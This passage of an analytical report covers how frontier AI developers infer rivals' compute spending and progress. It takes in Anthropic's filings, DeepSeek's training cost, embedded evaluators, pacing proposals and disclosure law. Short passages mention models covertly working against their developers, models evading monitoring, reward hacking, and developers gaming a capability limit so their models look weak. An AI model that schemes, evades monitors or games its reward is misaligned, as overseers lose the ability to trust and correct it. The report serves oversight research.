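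The totals of around $800 billion include between $125 billion and $150 billion for Google's chips from 2028 to 2031, for which Anthropic has no fixed commitment. Anthropic's own total excludes this amount and the AMD deal. Without them, Tom's Hardware's list comes to only $637 billion. Anthropic's commitment to Google grew by about $7 billion between the two filings, which still leaves roughly $250 billion of Anthropic's total unexplained. That $250 billion must have come from contracts, interest or last-minute deals that readers of the October filing could not add up.

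Outlets introduced some errors as they repeated the news. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes The Wall Street Journal as writing that most of the $450 billion in cloud deals was non-cancellable, but Asianet Newsable's summary described the full amount as non-cancellable.

The total runs to 2045, so it is the wrong number for predicting the next few models. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The twelve-month figure is the most useful of these for estimating how much compute Anthropic will have next year, although it leaves out anything else the company buys at short notice.

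### What other sources measure

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta publish their capital spending every quarter. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026), a Swedish report that cites Reuters, gives a forecast of more than 7.3 trillion kronor for their combined investment in 2026, about four-fifths of its figure for all of Anthropic's future commitments. The companies' quarterly figures are reliable, but they cover data centres for search, advertising and cloud customers as well as for AI research. Some of the spending is on chips for Anthropic, so adding Alphabet's capital spending to Anthropic's compute bill counts some of the same machines twice.

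A supplier's filings can reveal the price of a single contract. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found that SpaceX's prospectus disclosed a deal to supply Anthropic with compute for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a contract disclosed by a competitor as the largest then known to outsiders. Google's and Amazon's deals were bigger, but those companies reported them only as part of much larger totals. The SpaceX figure was soon out of date, because by October Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity.

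Company announcements give vaguer figures. In October 2025, Anthropic said it would spend "tens of billions" of dollars on up to one million of Google's AI chips (TPUs) and more than a gigawatt of capacity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic plans to secure up to one million Google TPUs by 2026*. A rival could take "tens of billions" to mean $20 billion or $90 billion.

Data centres are hard to hide. Local permits often list generators and electrical equipment, and satellite images show the buildings going up. Researchers at Epoch AI, an independent research group, look for cooling equipment in the images, work out how much heat it can remove, and infer how much power the site can use. Permits alone can be misleading. In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center published thermal images showing 33 gas turbines running at xAI's data centre in Memphis, though the company had applied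 for a permit for only 15.

To estimate a developer's costs from a data center's power capacity, an analyst has to guess which chips are inside, how busy they are and what the developer pays for them. The data center's owner may also not be its main user. SpaceX, for example, rents compute to both Anthropic and Google while developing its own models.

Prices are a large source of error in estimates of rivals' spending. Dwarkesh Patel's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (2026) cites a report that Google pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips. That is about $11 an hour per chip, roughly twice the spot price (the price for immediate rental without a long contract). An analyst who counted the chips correctly but assumed the spot price would have estimated Google's bill at about half the reported amount.

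Epoch AI also estimates spending directly. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, calculates that Anthropic's annual rate of spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Josh You also estimates that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year, but there are no published accounts to check that figure against. Four times the money buys less than four times the compute because prices are rising. Patel writes that spot prices rose more than 40% from their low in February.

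Outsiders find it even harder to estimate how developers divide their compute. Epoch estimated that about a quarter of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending went on running models for users, and Patel thought the share had since risen to about half or more. Anthropic's prospectus implies a share of at most 34%, even including free users. OpenAI may use its compute differently from Anthropic, or Patel's guess may be too high. OpenAI's accounts would help settle the question.

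### Suppliers and investors that see several rivals

Some companies can learn a developer's costs from the invoices they send it. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell Anthropic compute, resell Claude to their cloud customers and build competing models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). All three have also invested in Anthropic. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) puts Alphabet's stake at nearly 10% and Amazon's at close to 11%, both in non-voting shares.

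Google supplies chips to Anthropic and resells Claude, so it knows how many of its chips Anthropic has ordered, when they will arrive, and how much Google's own customers use Claude. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the three companies' clouds, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Anthropic has no comparable information about Google. It knows what Google charges for a chip, but not what the chip costs Google.

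It is unclear how much of this information reaches the people who build Google's models. Contracts may restrict who can use it, and competition law limits what rivals may exchange. But some senior executives presumably oversee both sides of the business, and they do not need exact figures to notice that Anthropic is planning for a much larger model.

Investment models with private costs take each developer's costs as given, which does not fit Google's position. Google sets part of Anthropic's costs and profits when Anthropic does well. At the offering price, its stake was worth about $149 billion, which should lower its enmity, in Armstrong and colleagues' terms. But Anthropic warned investors that the interests of partners such as Google "may not be fully aligned" with its own. A rival that sees a developer's orders can also decline to fill them. Anthropic disclosed that the big cloud companies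 had been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needed, according to Asianet Newsable's account of the draft.

Chip suppliers can also learn what several developers spend. Broadcom supplies Google's chips to Anthropic and is developing others with OpenAI. It also has to judge whether Anthropic can pay. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) describes a $63 billion financing deal under which Broadcom could owe lenders about $43 billion if Anthropic defaulted on its leases. Nvidia sells chips used by most frontier developers and agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares. Neither company builds a leading chatbot, so they have less reason than Google to use what they know against a customer, but they could still accidentally reveal some of it to another customer.

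A data vendor learns what developers are trying to teach their models. In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale prepared training data for several of Meta's competitors. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year. OpenAI was also winding down its work with Scale, but had started before the deal.

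Scale's customers feared that Meta would learn their research plans from the work they sent to Scale. Scale promised to protect their data, and no leak was publicly known, but some customers left because one was possible. Google could hire other vendors, but Anthropic would find it much harder to leave Google, Amazon and Microsoft while compute is scarce, however much those companies learn about Anthropic.

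### How to misread a training cost

In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a technical report on its model DeepSeek-V3. It put the cost of training at $5.576 million, which came from a simple calculation:

$$2.788 \text{ million chip-hours} \times \$2 \text{ per hour} = \$5.576 \text{ million}$$

The $2 was an assumed rental price for Nvidia's H800 chips, not an amount DeepSeek had paid. DeepSeek also stated in the report that its cost figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure excluded salaries and the cost of building the cluster as well.

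Few people outside the field noticed V3's reported training cost of $6 million until DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on January 20, 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests. Commentators compared the $6 million with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres. On January 27, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, a one-day record for any company, as investors worried that developers would need far fewer chips.

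Rivals read the figure more carefully, partly because they knew their own costs. In an essay that month, Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions. He thought V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend of falling costs. R1's release still affected the race. Altman called the model impressive for its price and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

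The stated cost was plausible. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter (a number in the model that it uses to process a given piece of text) and each token, or fragment of text. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^9) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

This works out to about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip over 2.788 million chip-hours. The H800 can theoretically manage about three times as many in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, and more in the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work. DeepSeek would therefore not have needed a secret stock of better chips to train the model in the chip-hours it claimed. Anyone could confirm the size of the model, because DeepSeek had released it, but outsiders had to trust DeepSeek's figure for the number of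 tokens.

The research company SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, a hedge fund, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek never published accounts that would confirm this. According to a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, turning V3 into R1 cost about $294,000 in chip time alone.

The figures of under $6 million for a single run and hundreds of millions or more for total spending could both be right. Investors had compared the cost of one company's final run with the cost of other companies' data centres, which would also serve customers and train many later models.

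### The cost of the next unit of capability

Total spending shows how much a developer can bring to a race and, when set against its cash, how long it could keep going. The cost of a training run shows roughly what it would take to repeat a result once the method is known. A race or investment model usually needs something else, which is how much a developer must pay to become a little more capable:

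$$\text{cost per unit of capability} = \text{price of compute} \times \text{compute needed per unit}$$

Contracts and market prices give rivals some idea of what a developer pays for an hour of chip time. The number of hours it needs depends on its training methods, its data and how many of its experiments fail, which developers try to keep secret. If one developer pays twice as much per hour as its rival but needs only a third as many hours to reach the same capability, it spends a third less. Someone who had seen only the two companies' contracts would think it spent twice as much.

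Dividing a developer's research spending by the improvement in its models would give rivals an unreliable estimate of what that improvement cost. Anthropic's $5.93 billion also paid for failed experiments, work on models it has not released and its own staff's use of Claude. Some of the improvement that customers saw in those six months came from research in earlier years. Improvement is also hard to measure, since scores on a benchmark such as ARC-AGI-3 can triple with a change of settings.

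Even an exact figure for a rival's costs would be an average over past work, while a developer deciding whether to speed up needs to know what the next step will cost, which can be very different. Suppose the compute that Anthropic bought at short notice in the third quarter cost twice as much as compute under its long contracts. The half of its spending that went on short-notice compute would then have bought a third of the total, and the average price would have been about 1.3 times the long-contract price. To go any faster that quarter, Anthropic would have had to pay twice the long-contract price, so a rival that relied on the average would have underestimated the cost of extra compute by a third.

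## Inspection, disclosure rules and agreements to share information

Anthropic's rivals can read its accounts, but they can't test its unreleased models or see how fast it is improving them. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators internal access to examine such things, and both published training data that developers normally keep secret.

### Evaluators inside the developers

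On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes this access as broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may talk to the six as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models.

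The evaluator METR can publish without Anthropic's permission. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thought the redactions were justified. Other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

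OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. Each has a defined task, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
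| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has the most detailed published terms. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes them, six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for a delay, and it can ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also withhold data to protect security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

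Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

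METR now works inside two close competitors, so it can help compare them but could also leak information from one to the other. Anthropic withholds its architecture partly for this reason, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six evaluators see. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

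Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the six will spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. If they reported no problems, that would be weak evidence about anything they had no time to read.

Earlier arrangements gave outsiders less information. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models, but only on released ones. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tested several developers' best internal models, and the developers then approved what non-public information it could disclose.

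### METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, under a separate agreement. It saw training data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones, and it interviewed staff. On November 5 it reported that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

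Released models alone could not settle whether AI progress had sped up. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looked only at them could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before. The internal models' scores made that argument untenable.

But Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, including an analysis of what might slow progress. METR could say that it had relied on redacted material, and it listed which evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR acknowledged in its statement, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public would have to trust its judgement far more than was ideal. Much of the redacted evidence was also ambiguous, so another evaluator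 might have interpreted it differently.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

This conflict is hard to avoid. To judge whether an acceleration will continue, an outsider needs to know what is causing it, and a rival that knows the cause can try to do the same. Information that outsiders need is easier to separate from information that helps rivals when the question is only how far a developer has got, because a test score shows that without explaining the method.

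Rivals still learned from the redacted report that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, that METR had found no major bottleneck ahead, and that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. They therefore knew of the newest model within about two months of the end of its training, without a release or leak. They also learned that such a speed-up was possible, which could keep a discouraged competitor working, as in Song and Zhao's model.

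The terms Anthropic announced in October allow it to redact only categories fixed in advance. It is unclear whether it could have redacted as much under those terms.

### Proposals to slow down together

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei asked developers to improve their models more slowly, with embedded evaluators as the first step. He wrote that American developers could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

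To use that rule, they would have to know how large the lead is. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. None had a clear answer. Benchmarks consistently put Chinese models months behind, but Qian found that fear of a hidden Chinese advantage influenced people more than the scores did. More accurate measurement might not help if people don't act on it.

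In a second essay on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the delay. Amodei also proposed a federal law that would require outside testing, embedded evaluators, and risk assessments both before training and before internal use. He argued that voluntary measures would not bind everyone.

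Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on a series of limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They would need a common measure of capability to do this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one eight days earlier.

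### Perplexity as a yardstick

*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at each of $N$ positions, then

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{log-perplexity}}$$

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4, and the log-perplexity is 1.39. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, and one that predicted every token with certainty would score 1. Researchers also call log-perplexity *pretraining loss* when they measure it on a model that has finished pretraining but not the later stages.

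In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the geometric mean probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47% between the first and last of these models. He expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, and proposes that developers agree not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models better. He acknowledged that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

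Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His main objection is that reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards, can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* report the figures he used for OpenAI's models:

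| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. It would also have encouraged developers to work more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because a badly designed reward can train a model to maximize its score. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could use the time below a limit to find better ways to train.

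Pachocki had conceded in his post that perplexity doesn't capture progress outside pretraining. He argues for it on the grounds that unexpected abilities come from pretraining, and that perplexity has stayed informative for years while benchmarks became less useful.

### How to game a limit

A measure that works well for research may stop working once developers have a reason to influence it. Kaplan also raised this objection. As oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises it, a developer can change its model's loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test.

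The three-token example shows one way. Suppose a second model splits the same passage into six shorter tokens and also gives the whole passage a probability of 1/64. Its perplexity is the sixth root of 64, or 2, and its log-perplexity is 0.69. It predicts the passage exactly as well as the first model, but under an agreement not to let log-perplexity fall below 1, only the first would be allowed. A developer near the limit could therefore stay within it by switching to longer tokens. Measuring perplexity per character would prevent this.

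Other tricks are harder to rule out. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so a developer using a similar test could make its model look weaker by leaving most code out of pretraining and teaching the model to program later. A developer that wanted to impress investors would instead train on text resembling the test. The limit gives developers a reason to look weak, and earlier examples showed that apparent weakness is hard to disprove.

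No outsider can repeat either company's measurement. Each company used its own data and code, so Kaplan warned that readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights. A rival therefore can't tell from the curves which company is ahead. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* concludes from the graph that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has improved rapidly since, and that OpenAI has an internal model well beyond GPT-6.2. A rival can see the same things.

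Kaplan would combine several measures and have embedded evaluators check them: a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is accelerating research. Anthropic had published some figures of this kind in September. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, and that 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of July. The compute figure is about as close as any developer has come to publishing the level of safety $s$ in the race models. But Anthropic decided what counted as safety, and it could have chosen a week when the share was unusually high.

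To prevent such relabelling, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* to limit the compute a developer spends on improving capabilities, and to count doubtful work as capabilities work. Outsiders can see compute more easily than a model's abilities, but a limit on compute would not account for improvements in efficiency. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

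### What developers must disclose by law

That disclosure also matters for California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, because the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models may fall below that threshold, but Anthropic publishes safety reports for its models anyway.

Under California's SB 53, the state receives information about AI developers that the public doesn't. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish its safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It can redact trade secrets if it describes what kind of information it removed and why. Developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, usually every three months, and reports of serious safety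 incidents, normally within 15 days. These submissions are exempt from public records requests, so the state may learn about an internal model that rivals don't know exists.

Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which adds third-party audits to the Californian approach, according to Zvi's *AI #170*.

In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, $10^{25}$ operations in training, which can be well before release. Developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, also send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each such model. The public gets at most a summary, and officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Meta declined to sign the code, but the law still applies to it. The Commission has been able to fine developers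 of these models since August 2026.

None of these rules requires a developer to publish what it pays for compute or how close its next model is. Voluntary disclosure leaves similar gaps. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, published that December by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and the largest American developers were in the middle. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and how people use their models. The loss curves and Anthropic's accounts have since filled some of these gaps, but only for two developers.

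### What competition law forbids

American and European competition law both make it risky for developers to send each other the figures directly. Under the US Sherman Act, an exchange of information between rivals can be illegal if it harms competition, even without an agreement to fix prices. Exchanges of recent or future figures in a market with few sellers cause the most concern. The EU's top court held in 2009 that a single meeting between competitors can be enough for a violation.

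Until the US government withdrew them in 2023, its guidelines for health care described a safe way to share prices and costs, which other industries also used. A third party had to collect the data, the figures had to be at least three months old, and each average had to combine at least five companies, none with more than a quarter of the total. Frontier AI has too few developers of similar size to meet the last condition. Data three months old would also be older than what a well-connected outsider already has, if Buck and Anders's estimate of 2.5 months is right.

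An agreement to slow down carries even more antitrust risk, because competitors would be jointly limiting what they develop. American courts usually weigh effects on competition, not other social benefits, so arguing that the agreement prevents a catastrophe may not help. The Supreme Court ruled in a 1940 case about oil companies that government encouragement isn't a defence in itself. The White House agreement in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI promised independent evaluations therefore doesn't settle whether such cooperation is legal. Joint research can qualify for milder treatment under a 1984 law, which would probably help developers that build safety tests together, but the law doesn't cover exchanges of cost information that the research doesn't need.

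Competition law thus favours developers releasing information separately and publicly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their loss curves. It also gives developers a reason to ask for legislation, since companies may lobby together for a rule that they couldn't safely agree on among themselves.

### Who learns what

| Arrangement | Evaluators | Regulators | Rivals and the public |
|---|---|---|---|
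| METR at Anthropic | Most internal evidence on risk | What METR publishes | METR's conclusions and unredacted evidence |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Evidence on agreed safety questions | What the assessors publish | Conclusions, with evidence OpenAI allows |
| SB 53 | No right of access | Risks from internal use, incidents | Safety framework, reports on new frontier models |
| EU law and code | Access for some outside tests | Notice of large models, detailed reports | Summaries at most |
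| Published loss curves | Nothing further | The trend | The trend |

None of these arrangements gives rivals their own source of information, but they can interpret what is made public better than most readers because they can compare it with their own figures.

A regulator's knowledge helps little in the models if the regulator keeps it secret. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the rival itself has to learn that a developer has changed course. A regulator could remove this need by enforcing a limit, because each developer could then rely on the penalty instead of watching the other. But California's and the EU's rules mostly require developers to assess and report risks, not to stop at a given capability.

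In the investment models, developers need to know their rivals' costs, which evaluators don't report. But developers can sustain pacing without knowing each other's costs or methods. An evaluator could publicly confirm, every few weeks, that each developer was still below an agreed limit. This would shorten the detection lag, and each side would know that the other had seen the confirmation. It would also reveal less than a full curve, so developers wouldn't learn how close they were to each other, the knowledge that makes openness dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

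METR is in the best position to do this. It is free to publish on Anthropic's practices, so it could report whether pretraining really waits until January. Its two assessments at OpenAI cover alignment and monitoring, so Anthropic can't count on a matching report about OpenAI.
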